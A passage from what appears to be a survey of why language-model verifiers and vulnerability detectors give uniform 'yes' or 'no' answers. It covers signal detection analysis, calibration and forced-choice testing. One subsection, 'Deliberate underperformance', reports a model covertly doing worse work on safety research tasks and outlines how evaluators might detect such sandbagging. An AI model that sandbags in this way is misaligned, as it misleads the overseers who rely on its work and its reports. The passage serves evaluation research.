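The opposite pattern, near-uniform "yes" answers, is at least as strong. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, gave two small models 2,740 samples of Java code from the OWASP Benchmark, a public test for security tools. The prompt asked the models to identify vulnerabilities and reply with only a verdict. Llama 3.1 8B flagged every vulnerable sample and all but eight of the 1,325 safe ones (99.4%).

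Qwen3-8B flagged 83% of the vulnerable samples and 76% of the safe ones, and its behaviour depended heavily on the type of vulnerability:

- On command injection, where an attacker can slip instructions to the operating system into a program's input, it flagged every sample, vulnerable or safe.
- On insecure cookies, it flagged 8% of the vulnerable samples and none of the safe ones.
- On trust boundary violations, where a program mixes trusted and untrusted data, it flagged 25% of the vulnerable samples and 26% of the safe ones.

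With the same prompt, the same model answered "yes" every time on one type of flaw, "no" nearly every time on another, and gave an uninformative mix of answers on a third. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model reacts to words in the code that it associates with vulnerabilities, and that these associations are stronger for some types of flaw than for others.

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, found uniform "yes" answers from much stronger models. The test used 105 sets of financial statements based on the filings of large American companies. Panda changed one number in each of 62 sets and left the other 43 clean. The prompt gave the models a checklist of accounting relationships to verify, such as whether the parts of a subtotal add up. In seven of the 14 complete runs, including runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the model flagged all 105 sets, including the 43 clean ones. GPT-4.1 and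 DeepSeek R1 flagged 41 of the 43 clean sets.

The statements were simplified and left out some items that the published totals included. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets, which included assets not listed in the simplified statement, were $35.0 billion. Panda examined all 41 of GPT-4.1's false alarms and found that 39 pointed to a real but harmless discrepancy of this sort.

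An ordinary program made the same mistake when it had a similar checklist. Panda wrote a checker that tested 15 relationships that held exactly in the clean data. On the full set of nearly 2,000 statements, it raised no false alarms and caught 53% of the errors. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, including some that depended on missing items, it flagged every statement. The program had no bias towards either answer, so the incomplete checklist alone was enough to produce uniform "yes" answers.

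The checklist did not affect every model this way. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors and raised no false alarms. Some of those errors were easy to spot because the altered numbers had stray decimals. After Panda rounded them, Sonnet's recall fell to 79%, still without any false alarms. Gemma 3 27B caught half of the errors and flagged 21% of the clean statements. The checklist's wording does not fully explain the uniform answers, because MiniMax M2.5, one of the models that flagged everything, also did so under two other prompts.

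### Verifiers that reject every solution

A model can also give reasonably varied verdicts overall but the same verdict on every solution to a particular task. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as fixing a bug or cancelling a customer's booking. For each task, a model wrote a program, or verifier, to check other agents' solutions instead of judging them directly. The researchers then ran each verifier on hidden solutions, some valid and some invalid. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 solutions.

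The study calls a valid solution "positive", so its "true positive rate" is the share of valid solutions that a verifier accepts. A valid solution is a sound item in the terms used here, and rejecting it is a false alarm. Across 19 models, the verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid ones. Recall was therefore high, but so were false alarms. (Some verifiers crashed or gave no usable verdict, but outright rejections made up between 57% and 100% of each model's failures to accept a valid solution.)

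Most false rejections came from verifiers that failed every solution to their task, valid or invalid, which Yin and colleagues call "all-reject" verifiers. In the detailed records of nine models, these verifiers caused between 87.9% and 96.0% of all false rejections. GPT-6 Astra wrote a separate batch of verifiers under four settings, and in each setting between 68 and 75 of the 222 were all-reject. The figures imply that the remaining verifiers accepted more than 90% of valid solutions on average. So the model wrote a fairly good verifier for about two thirds of the tasks and a useless one for the rest, rather than being moderately too strict on every task.

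A single mistaken rule can make a verifier reject everything. In one shopping task, the verifier had to count a customer's office items, but its list of office products left out headphones. It counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions. In a banking task, the verifier's list of allowed operations omitted a harmless lookup that the task permitted, and the verifier also rejected all nine valid solutions.

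Testing a single valid solution could have revealed the faults in many of these verifiers. Yin and colleagues traced the cause of the rejections in 16 faulty verifiers. For eight of them, the agent submitted the verifier without seeing it accept a complete valid solution. For the other eight, the agent had tested only solutions that happened to satisfy the mistaken rule.

### Does weakness predict "no"?

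If weakness itself led models to answer "no", a given weak model should lean that way in every test. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked models to identify fabricated or incorrect references in a set of 1,119, and most of the models could not look anything up. Four small Qwen3 models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, flagged more than 95% of the references as fabricated or incorrect. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, had leaned towards "no" on the C programs.

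The table compares three models that appear in more than one of these studies. Each cell gives recall and then the false-alarm rate. For the C programs, the false-alarm rate includes any unusable responses on sound programs.

| Model | C programs | Java security | Citations | Financial statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49% / 9% | 83% / 76% | flagged over 95% of all items | not tested |
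| DeepSeek R1 | 85% / 6% | not tested | 90% / 62% | 98% / 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% / 4% | not tested | 91% / 70% | 100% / 100% |

DeepSeek V3.2 wrongly flagged 4% of the sound C programs, 70% of the correct references and all of the clean financial statements. A fixed preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain this range. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the tests differ in subject matter, wording and definition of a flaw.

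Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence. Kim and colleagues tried four wordings of their prompt on 150 references, and the wording changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which suggests that the prompt shifted each model's own tendency without removing it. Chen and colleagues replaced the code in the Java samples with its syntax tree, written out as text, and Qwen3-8B's false-alarm rate rose from 76% to 99.9%.

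Training also affects whether a model leans toward "yes" or "no". Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on flawed and sound programs in C and C++, then retested it on Java. After training on about 3,100 examples, it flagged 87% of the safe Java samples. After two passes through a set of about 70,700, it flagged all of them. On insecure cookies, the smaller training set raised recall from 8% to 97% and false alarms from zero to 81%, even though it contained no examples of that flaw. The model had become more likely to report vulnerabilities in general, and its new "yes" answers separated flawed code from safe code only slightly better than guessing would.

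The software around a model can have an equally large effect. On a booking task in VerifierBench, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one verifier while running in a simple agent program called Pi and another while running in OpenAI's Codex. Both verifiers rejected all 20 invalid solutions. The Pi verifier accepted all seven valid ones, while the Codex verifier accepted none because it required the record of the agent's actions to follow a particular format.

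On the C programs, Qwen3-Coder's recall rose from 38.7% with 30 billion parameters to 74.8% with 480 billion, while its accuracy on sound programs fell only from 97.5% to 93.7%. In VerifierBench, by contrast, the weaker models tended to report too many flaws and so accepted fewer valid solutions. The lowest-ranked model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, accepted 21% of the valid solutions, against 67% for the top-ranked GPT-6 Astra.

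In other results, size makes little difference. The three Mistral models tested on C programs had recalls of 41.7%, 42.1% and 50.2%, although the largest, with 675 billion parameters, was more than 80 times the size of the smallest. GPT-OSS-20B caught more violations than either the largest Mistral model or the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. The researchers infer that training matters more than scale. They did not compare the 14 models' training data, though further training on records of real bugs raised Qwen3-8B's recall. On the financial statements, GPT-5.5 flagged everything, while the far smaller Gemma 3 27B did not.

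What a model knows can matter as much as its general strength. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the correct references in Kim and colleagues' main set, but 76% in a set of papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for its training data. Most of the models in that comparison tended to treat unfamiliar papers as fabricated. By contrast, a model that cannot trace the code in a long C program tends to answer "OKAY", so models that lack the information they need can default to either answer.

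Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect this. When d′ is zero, recall equals the false-alarm rate, but both can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Weakness makes the model's answers uninformative, and whether they are mostly "yes" or "no" then depends on the prompt, the task and the model's training, including any habitual preference for either word.

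## Why would a model miss a flaw and answer "no"?

One of the C programs in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* fills an array with 1,024 arbitrary numbers, then steps through it until it reaches a zero. The array's last position is 1,023, so if it contains no zero, the loop reads past the end, at position 1,024, before the program's safety check can stop it. Qwen3-8B classified the program as safe in all eight runs. The reasoning in one response was that the array was in valid memory, but it did not work out which positions the loop would read.

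Several things have to go right before a model reports this flaw:

- The prompt has to contain the information that reveals it. If the prompt left out the length of the array, nobody could tell whether position 1,024 was out of bounds.
- The model has to consider the case that triggers the flaw, which here is an array with no zero.
- It has to keep searching until it gets there.
- It has to recognise the result as a violation and not explain it away.
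- The evidence has to exceed the model's criterion.
- The response has to contain a verdict that the scoring program can read.

To answer "yes" because it found the flaw, a model must get past all six points, so moderate losses multiply. If it gets past each point 80% of the time, its recall is 0.8⁶, or 26%. A model that fails at any point may answer "no", but in the Java and citation tests, several models mostly answered "yes" when they had found nothing.

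### Missing information

Many tests give the model a single function without the rest of its program. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* that such tests underestimate what models can do. In one example, a function calls a helper, erealloc, to enlarge a block of memory, and then writes to it. An ordinary memory request can fail and return nothing usable, which would make the write a bug. But erealloc stops the whole program when a request fails, so the bug cannot occur. GPT-4o received the function without the helper's code and reported a vulnerability, which was reasonable given the code it had.

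The same gap can produce a wrong "none". If the helper did return an unusable result, the function would be flawed. But if the helper's name suggested that it stopped the program, a model that could not see the helper's code might reasonably call the function safe. The answer key would count this as a miss, though it would not measure the model's ability.

Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 pairs of functions, each pair a vulnerable function and its patched version. When the models saw only the function, most scored between 50% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then added the surrounding code, including type declarations, global variables and two levels of called functions. In their full dataset, this context averages 13,249 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), while the functions average 1,574. With the context, DeepSeek-R1 scored 67%, even though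 it now also had to identify the right vulnerability.

This is good evidence that the earlier tests were unfair, but it explains few wrong "no" answers, because missing context had mainly led the models to say "yes" wrongly. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Precision rose from little better than chance to nearly 80% in the largest models, while recall stayed at or below about 50%. The comparison also changed more than the context. The new prompts marked the variables and statements relevant to the vulnerability, and under the strict scoring, a model that flagged patched code for an unrelated reason got further attempts.

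The prompt can affect how a model handles missing information. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) told their models to analyse only the function supplied and to avoid assumptions about missing context. One version of the prompt also asked them to consider whether the function alone was enough evidence. These are sensible precautions against invented bugs, but a model that follows them has a reason to answer "non-vulnerable" whenever the flaw depends on code it cannot see.

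### Searches that miss the case

When the prompt does contain everything needed, the model's written reasoning gives some idea of where it went wrong. The researchers who ran the C tests examined all 1,069 violations that the 14 models missed in a single run. They read some of the responses themselves and had Claude Opus 4.7 sort all of them into five categories:

| Property | All misses | Missed the triggering case | Saw the bug but dismissed it | Reasoned wrongly | Confused "can" with "must" | Superficial |
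|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 273 | 186 | 77 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Reachability | 241 | 88 | 50 | 79 | 13 | 11 |
| No overflow | 214 | 85 | 68 | 57 | 4 | 0 |
| No data races | 205 | 106 | 72 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Termination | 136 | 9 | 25 | 36 | 66 | 0 |
| All properties | 1,069 | 474 (44%) | 292 (27%) | 207 (19%) | 84 (8%) | 12 (1%) |

In the largest category, the model never considered the input or sequence of events that causes the violation. Qwen3-8B made this kind of mistake on the array program, where it never worked out that the loop could reach position 1,024.

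In other cases, the model examined the relevant part but made a mistake about it. One program contains a function that calls itself with a smaller number each time and returns once the number is below 3. When a call returns, the call that made it continues to the next line, which triggers the error. Ministral 3 8B recognized that the calls would end but concluded that the program would never reach the error.

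Another program repeatedly changes two numbers. If the first is smaller, the program swaps them. If the first is larger, it raises the second to match, and if they are equal, it subtracts one from the first. Starting from 4 and 5, the pair becomes 5 and 4, then 5 and 5, then 4 and 5 again, so the loop never ends. Seven of the 14 models got this wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued that the first number would keep falling until it reached zero, but trying a single pair of values would have disproved this.

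Nearly half of the misses on termination come from a different problem, confusing "can" with "must". In one program, a loop continues until an arbitrary value ends it. Mistral Large 3 answered that the program terminates because the value can end the loop at any point. But the task was to say whether every possible run ends, and a run continues forever if the value never ends the loop. The model correctly answered the easier question of whether a run can end, and a clearer prompt might have been enough to correct the mistake.

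Wrong reasoning also caused 73 of the 148 false alarms in the same run, far fewer than the 207 misses it caused, although the test had equal numbers of flawed and sound programs. A likely reason is that a mistake can cause a miss by hiding the only execution that fails, but to cause a false alarm it has to create a failure that doesn't exist. If so, careless reasoning produces more wrong "no" answers than wrong "yes" answers even in a model with no preference for either.

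The percentages are less certain than the counts suggest. Claude Opus 4.7, which classified the misses, was one of the 14 models tested, so it also classified its own. The researchers don't report how often people agreed with its labels. It could judge only what each model wrote, which may differ from what led to the verdict. The largest category is also broad. It covers any response that never mentions the triggering case, whether the model searched hard and overlooked it or hardly searched.

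### Searches that stop early

Tests where the amount of work needed is known give better evidence about how hard models search. In one such test, *RELIC* (2026), Petty, Hu and colleagues gave eight models a grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. The grammar is a set of replacement rules. In a small example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, and B becomes E F, while C, D, E and F become the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72. This grammar can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72".

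Justifying a "yes" requires a derivation, a sequence of grammar rules that builds the string. Finding one can take a long search, but anyone can check it afterwards. To justify a "no", a model has to rule out every possible derivation. The task therefore resembles a search for a counterexample, where strings that the grammar can produce correspond to flawed programs.

Petty and colleagues generated 200 random grammars, the largest with close to 500 rules for combining symbols. For each grammar, they aimed to produce ten valid and ten invalid strings at every length from 1 to 50. Because the grammars were new, the models could not have memorised the answers. The standard algorithms for checking a string take time proportional to the number of rules multiplied by the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long needs about eight times the work. A model that followed one of these algorithms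 would have to write much more for longer strings.

The models' token use rose at first, peaked on fairly short strings at around a tenth of the permitted maximum, and then fell, so the output limit can't explain why they stopped writing more. Accuracy dropped sharply between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model, and every model was at or near chance on the largest grammars. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, with a balanced accuracy of 70%.

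Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the strategies in the full responses of the three GPT-4.1 models, and checked its classifications against human ones. On short strings, the models often tried to build a derivation or to prove that none existed. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from features such as the length of the string. One model correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string lacked a symbol that was not in the grammar. OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so for those two the shift to guessing is an inference from their falling token counts.

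Petty and colleagues call this switch from searching to guessing "quiet quitting". GPT-4.1 answered "no" to most strings of every length. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano answered "yes" more often as the strings grew, and almost every time by 50 symbols. All three models had switched to guessing, so giving up does not explain which answer a model settles on. When the prompt asks for a counterexample, though, "none" is the easiest reply for a model that has given up, because it would have to invent a case to support a "yes".

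It is less clear whether models that stop early could have succeeded by continuing. Petty and colleagues believe that better strategies would have worked, and in theory models of this type can solve the task if they write enough. But some responses followed a valid method and still failed because they accumulated mistakes.

Petty and colleagues also checked whether small models had misunderstood the task by training two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, on grammars and strings with the correct answers. Accuracy did not improve significantly, which suggests that misunderstanding was not the main problem. However, the training examples gave only the final answers and did not show how to construct a derivation.

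The models in this experiment date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The effect of length persists in later models, however. On the C programs, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 92% of all violations but 78% of those in programs of 101 to 200 lines. These figures don't show whether it searched less on the longer programs or searched just as much and missed more.

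A model may also stop looking because it has already found a flaw. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had a language model insert one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities into long source files, then asked five models to list every type of vulnerability present. On files in C, the recall of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 70% with one vulnerability to 24% with three, 21% with five and 15% with nine. It therefore found roughly one vulnerability per file however many there were (about 0.7, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.3, respectively).

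Pushkar and colleagues describe this as "giving up" after finding a few issues. That description fits the Qwen figures, but the study did not measure the models' effort, and other results fit less well. Llama 3.3 70B found about four of the nine vulnerabilities in a C file, so it did not stop at the first. On Python files, its recall rose from 51% with one vulnerability to 59% with nine. Part of the decline may also come from how the bugs were inserted. If the model asked to insert nine bugs inserted fewer, the bugs it left out would still count as misses.

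Early stopping matters even when a test asks about one particular flaw, because a model that reports a different bug and stops will be counted as missing the one in the answer key. Under Li and colleagues' strict scoring, for example, a "vulnerable" verdict on a vulnerable function is a miss if the explanation names the wrong cause.

### Flaws that the model sees and dismisses

In 27% of the misses on the C programs, the response described the bug and then argued that it did not matter. For example, one program clears 41 bytes of memory for a structure that is 40 bytes long. Devstral 2 worked out both numbers correctly, but argued that the extra byte was still in the program's working memory and would not cause a crash, and answered "OKAY". The argument may well be true in practice, but the prompt defined memory safety as a rule that every access must obey, whether or not breaking it causes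 a crash.

A score of zero on such an item is especially misleading, since the model found the flaw. If the models had reported every bug they dismissed, their average recall would have risen from about 69% to 77%. Telling the model that harmless violations count may be enough to fix this, although it could also increase false alarms.

Longer reasoning can give a model more chances to abandon a correct answer. Li and colleagues made a 14-billion-parameter model reason for longer by repeatedly adding "Wait" to its output. Accuracy rose at first and then fell below its starting point, while recall tended to decline as the model became more cautious. Reversals can also produce false alarms. In six of 21 patched functions that DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged but a model without the same reasoning training passed, R1 had reached the right conclusion before reversing it.

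### Context that moves the criterion

When a model notices a bug but dismisses it, the response shows this, whereas a stricter criterion for answering "yes" may leave no trace in the response. Experiments can reveal such a change in criterion by keeping the items the same and changing something irrelevant to whether they are flawed.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three models to check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In some runs, the model had already checked a different solution and responded to a request to repair it earlier in the conversation. In the control runs, the conversation contained an unrelated exchange of similar length. The question was identical in both. The earlier check and repair reduced false alarms in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings, by between 2.8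 and 11.5 percentage points.

To separate sensitivity from the criterion, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested the models on flawed solutions. Under the main wording, recall was 0.3 to 1.6 points lower than in runs with no earlier exchange. The criterion moved towards "no" in all 15 combinations, and sensitivity did not change detectably in any. The experiment could have missed a small gain in sensitivity, because it estimated sensitivity (d′) only half as precisely as the criterion (c).

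The result does not apply to every model. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models beforehand because explicit instructions to be strict or lenient barely affected their false alarms. On one of these, the earlier audit raised false alarms by 1.6 points.

In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, irrelevant context moved the criterion the other way, toward rejection. As the assistant's account of its own checks became more elaborate, qwen3-next-80b's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of two Claude Opus models rose by 8 and 11 percentage points. About 60% of all the wrong rejections included a complaint that the review didn't make clear which restaurant it described. When the researchers added the restaurants' names to the reviews, that complaint disappeared and qwen3-next-80b's rate under the most elaborate account fell to 65%.

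These shifts are too small to produce uniform "no" answers by themselves. The figures for Ministral-3-14B, the model that the earlier audit affected most, imply that c rose by about 0.16. For qwen3-next-80b, c moved by 0.76 towards "yes". If sensitivity stayed the same, a shift of 0.16 towards "no" would reduce a recall of 50% to 44%, and a shift of 0.76 would reduce it to 22%. Reducing it to 5% would take a shift of 1.64. A smaller shift would be enough for a model with weak evidence, because its recall would already be low. If its recall were 16%, a shift of 0.76 would reduce it to 4%.

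### Responses without a readable verdict

A model that finds the flaw and decides to report it can still be recorded as answering "no". It may reach its output limit before giving a verdict, or give the verdict in a form that the scoring program does not recognise. A scoring program could treat anything other than a clear "yes" as "no". Lu and Lagaisse calculate a "valid-only" score, which leaves out unreadable responses, and a "conservative" score, which counts them as wrong.

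The choice of rule can change the results considerably. The C tests included a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers trained on records of real bugs and let reason at length before answering. It often ran out of space, and gave no readable verdict on 14.1% of the sound programs and 12.7% of the flawed ones. The table shows the results for the same responses under each rule. The researchers report the rates for the first two rules, and the remaining figures follow from those rates.

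| Treatment of responses without a verdict | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 77.1% | 9.2% | 2.07 | 0.29 |
| Count them as wrong | 67.3% | 22.0% | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Count them as "no" | 67.3% | 7.9% | 1.86 | 0.48 |

Counting unreadable responses as wrong makes the model seem much less able to tell flawed programs from sound ones, because each unfinished response on a sound program is scored as a false alarm. Counting them as "no" makes the model seem more biased toward "no" than it was. Leaving them out avoids both problems but can make the model look better than it is, since it tends to reach the output limit on long programs, which are also the hardest. Tripling the permitted output raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points, and at least a tenth of the responses still had no verdict.

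Another version of the model, trained on the same records in plain text, produced no verdict in 45% of its responses. Its reported recall was 33%. If the responses without a verdict were spread evenly over flawed and sound programs, its recall on the rest would be about 60%. Someone who saw only the reported figure might conclude that the model had labeled two thirds of the flawed programs safe.

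### Deliberate underperformance

All these explanations assume that the model is trying to find the flaw. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on making AI more capable.

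If a model misses flaws because it lacks the ability to find them, its recall should not depend on the stated purpose of the work. Evaluators can therefore present the same programs with different purposes and compare the results. A difference in recall would not prove that the model was deliberately withholding flaws, because a change of context can also change how readily it answers "yes". The evidence would be stronger if the difference remained when the model had to choose which of two programs was flawed, or if the model identified the bug in its reasoning and decided not to report it.

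## Can a model that answers "no" still tell flawed from sound?

A model that rarely reports flaws may still have good information about which items are flawed. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested language models on research proposals whose soundness experts had also judged. With the standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B flagged 5.4% of the unsound proposals and none of the sound ones. With a more "aggressive" prompt, it flagged 55.6% of the unsound proposals and 25.6% of the sound ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8. A model with the same d′ but a threshold strict enough to flag only 5.4% of the unsound proposals would flag about 0.8% of the sound ones, which could easily be none in a small set. The near-uniform answers therefore fit a model that had this information under both prompts but required stronger evidence to report a flaw under the standard one.

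A change in answers under a new prompt does not prove that the model could already tell flawed from sound, because the prompt can change how well the model works as well as its criterion. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tried instructions to be cautious or liberal on models that were answering factual questions. The cautious instruction barely moved the criterion but lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Instead of urging the model to be bolder, evaluators can read the probabilities behind the verdict, correct them for the model's general preference for one word, or make the model choose between two items.

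### Ranking items by their scores

Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. An evaluator with access to these numbers can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the point where the verdict begins, and turn them into a score called the log-odds:

s(x) = log P("yes" | x) − log P("no" | x)

The score is positive when "yes" is the more probable answer and negative when "no" is. Here are six invented programs, with the model choosing whichever answer is more probable:

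| Program | True state | P("yes") | Log-odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flawed | 40% | −0.41 | no |
| 2 | flawed | 31% | −0.80 | no |
| 3 | flawed | 22% | −1.27 | no |
| 4 | sound | 10% | −2.20 | no |
| 5 | sound | 6% | −2.75 | no |
| 6 | sound | 3% | −3.48 | no |

Every verdict is "no", so recall is zero. Yet each flawed program has a higher score than each sound one.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this. The evaluator sets a threshold above all the scores, so that no program is flagged, then lowers it one program at a time, plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at each step. Programs 1, 2 and 3 cross the threshold before any of the sound programs, so recall climbs to 100% while the false-alarm rate stays at zero. The curve runs straight up and then straight across, and the area under it is 1.

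This area is also the share of flawed–sound pairs in which the flawed item has the higher score. The six programs form nine such pairs, and the flawed program has the higher score in all nine. If program 3 had a "yes" probability of 5% instead of 22%, it would outrank only program 6. The area would then be 7/9, or 0.78, and every verdict would still be "no". Uninformative scores give an area of 0.5 on average.

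The area does not depend on the model's criterion. The earlier model with a d′ of 2 would have an area of about 0.92 even if its criterion were so strict that it almost never flagged anything. But a small test can produce a high area by chance. If three flawed and three sound programs were scored at random, the three flawed ones would rank on top once in 20 tries on average.

The evaluator also has to choose which words to score. A request for a counterexample has no single word that means "yes", because the alternative to "none" is a particular input, perhaps a long one. Comparing the probability of a common word with that of a rare string would mostly measure how common they are. Cacioli found a related problem when correct answers were worded as in an answer key. Models mostly gave these answers no higher probability than their own wrong answers, though clearly higher probability than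 random wrong answers. A model's own mistakes are fluent, and fluency raises their probability. Asking separately whether the program has a flaw, and scoring "yes" and "no", is safer but slightly changes the test.

Many companies do not release these probabilities for their models. An evaluator can instead ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. Program 1 would get about 40 "yes" answers in 100 runs and program 6 about three. This score is coarser, and if the probability of "yes" is one in a thousand, 100 runs will usually produce none. Repeated runs do have an advantage for models that reason at length before answering. The reasoning may push the probability of "yes" close to 0% or 100% by the time the model gives its verdict, whereas repeated runs show how often the reasoning leads to each answer.

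Repeated runs depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. For a one-word verdict, a higher temperature does little more than shift the criterion toward "yes", because it divides the log-odds by a constant and leaves their ranking unchanged. For longer answers, it also changes which answer the model writes, and therefore what the experiment measures. Cacioli ran three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at seven temperatures, in 168,000 trials, and used the probability of each answer to predict whether it was correct. From the lowest temperature to the highest, the criterion shifted and the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.07 to 0.15. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34% over the same range. Evaluators who compare models by repeated runs need to fix the temperature and report it.

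### Subtracting the preference for a label

A good ranking does not yet give usable verdicts. Calibration methods supply them by replacing the usual cut-off of zero with a reference point b, which estimates how strongly the model prefers one word to the other regardless of the item. The corrected answer is "yes" when s(x) − b is above zero. The methods differ in how they find b:

- Contextual calibration puts a meaningless text such as "N/A" in place of the item and reads the log-odds there.
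- Batch calibration takes the average log-odds over the test items themselves.
- RBCorr takes the average over a separate set of labelled items, with equal numbers for each correct answer.

The log-odds for the six programs average −1.82, which corresponds to a "yes" probability of 14%. Using that average as the cut-off makes all six verdicts correct. Calibration subtracts the same number from every score, which doesn't change their ranking, so it shifts the criterion without affecting sensitivity.

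Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested the third method on 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. They used a smaller and a larger model from each family, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The questions included four yes-or-no sets, each with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and the models leaned moderately towards "no" on these sets. The table gives the accuracy of the smaller Llama model before and after correction.

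| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B (base) | Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% → 86.6% | 78.8% → 84.6% |
| bAbI (reading comprehension) | 59.0% → 87.9% | 86.6% → 88.7% |
| COMPS (properties of things) | 79.0% → 87.0% | 86.3% → 86.3% |
| EWoK (everyday knowledge) | 65.9% → 72.5% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

The bAbI questions are simple, such as whether Julie is in the park after she has travelled there. The base model gave the same answer to 91% of them. That answer was correct for half of all the questions, so the model could reach its 59.0% accuracy only if all its other answers were right. Judged by accuracy alone, the model was slightly better than guessing, but its scores already contained enough information to reach 87.9%.

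On EWoK, the base model was also heavily biased, giving one answer about 80% of the time. Correction removed nearly all of the bias but raised accuracy by only 6.6 points, so a strong bias doesn't show that a model has much hidden ability. On multiple-choice exam questions, where the two Llama models already had little bias, RBCorr changed accuracy by less than one point either way. Contextual calibration made the base model 10 to 14 points worse on those questions, so the "N/A" input it uses is not always neutral.

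A correction measured in one setting rarely works in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Corrections passed this test in 22% of transfers between question sets, 10% between models and 10% between prompts. An evaluator therefore has to measure the preference again for each combination of model, prompt and type of item. About 100 labelled questions were generally enough for this.

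The labelled set should contain equal numbers of flawed and sound items, because the average score rises with the share of flawed ones. Batch calibration uses no labels, so its items can't be balanced this way. It tends to produce about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers, so on real code where one program in 100 is flawed, it would flag roughly half of all programs.

### Answers that ignore the question

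In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) studied uniform answers directly. They gave five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters a few labelled example sentences, followed by a new sentence to label. Two of the models write from left to right, as most language models do. The other three are diffusion models, which fill in a masked answer over several passes. Guo and Yuan also tested 20 different pairs of words as labels. They use the term "label collapse" for cases where a model gives the same label regardless of the sentence.

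The choice of label words had a large effect. With eight examples, all five models answered "circle" every time when the labels were "circle" and "square". When the labels were "yes" and "no", the two left-to-right models always answered "yes", while the diffusion models gave a fairly even mix. For film reviews, four of the five models answered "positive" about 90% of the time when the labels were "positive" and "negative". When the labels for the same reviews were "strong" and "weak", all five did the task well. An evaluator who sees uniform verdicts can therefore learn something by changing only the label words.

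Accuracy on a balanced test separates collapsed models from healthy ones under Guo and Yuan's definitions, which count a model as collapsed only if its accuracy is at most 60% and as healthy only if it is at least 85%. Their claim that accuracy can hide collapse is therefore overstated. Accuracy cannot separate a collapsed model from one that guesses, but counting the "yes" and "no" answers can. The log-odds are useful instead for finding out whether a collapsed model still has information about the items.

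Models that gave the same answer to every input could often still tell the inputs apart. Guo and Yuan applied batch calibration to 45 collapsed combinations of model and label pair. The corrected answers were balanced in all 45, which they take as a sign that a single fixed preference caused the collapse. That result is weak evidence, because subtracting the average puts roughly half the scores above zero even if they are random noise. The change in accuracy is a better test. Accuracy recovered in 36 combinations and reached at least 89% in 25 of those. In the other nine, the corrected scores had no information about the sentences. Finding a flaw in a program is much harder than judging the tone of a film review, so the proportion that recovers could be quite different for verifiers.

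### Choosing between a flawed item and its repaired twin

A forced-choice test works without access to the model's probabilities. The evaluator shows the model a flawed program and a repaired version of it, and asks which one contains the flaw, without allowing "neither" as an answer. The evaluator then repeats the question with the programs in the opposite order. A model that always picks the program shown first will be right once per pair and score 50%.

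The proportion of correct choices, p, can be converted into a sensitivity. In the bell-curve model, the evidence from the flawed program is on average d′ higher than the evidence from the sound one. Each varies with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of √2. The model chooses correctly when the difference is above zero, which gives

d′ = √2 × z(p)

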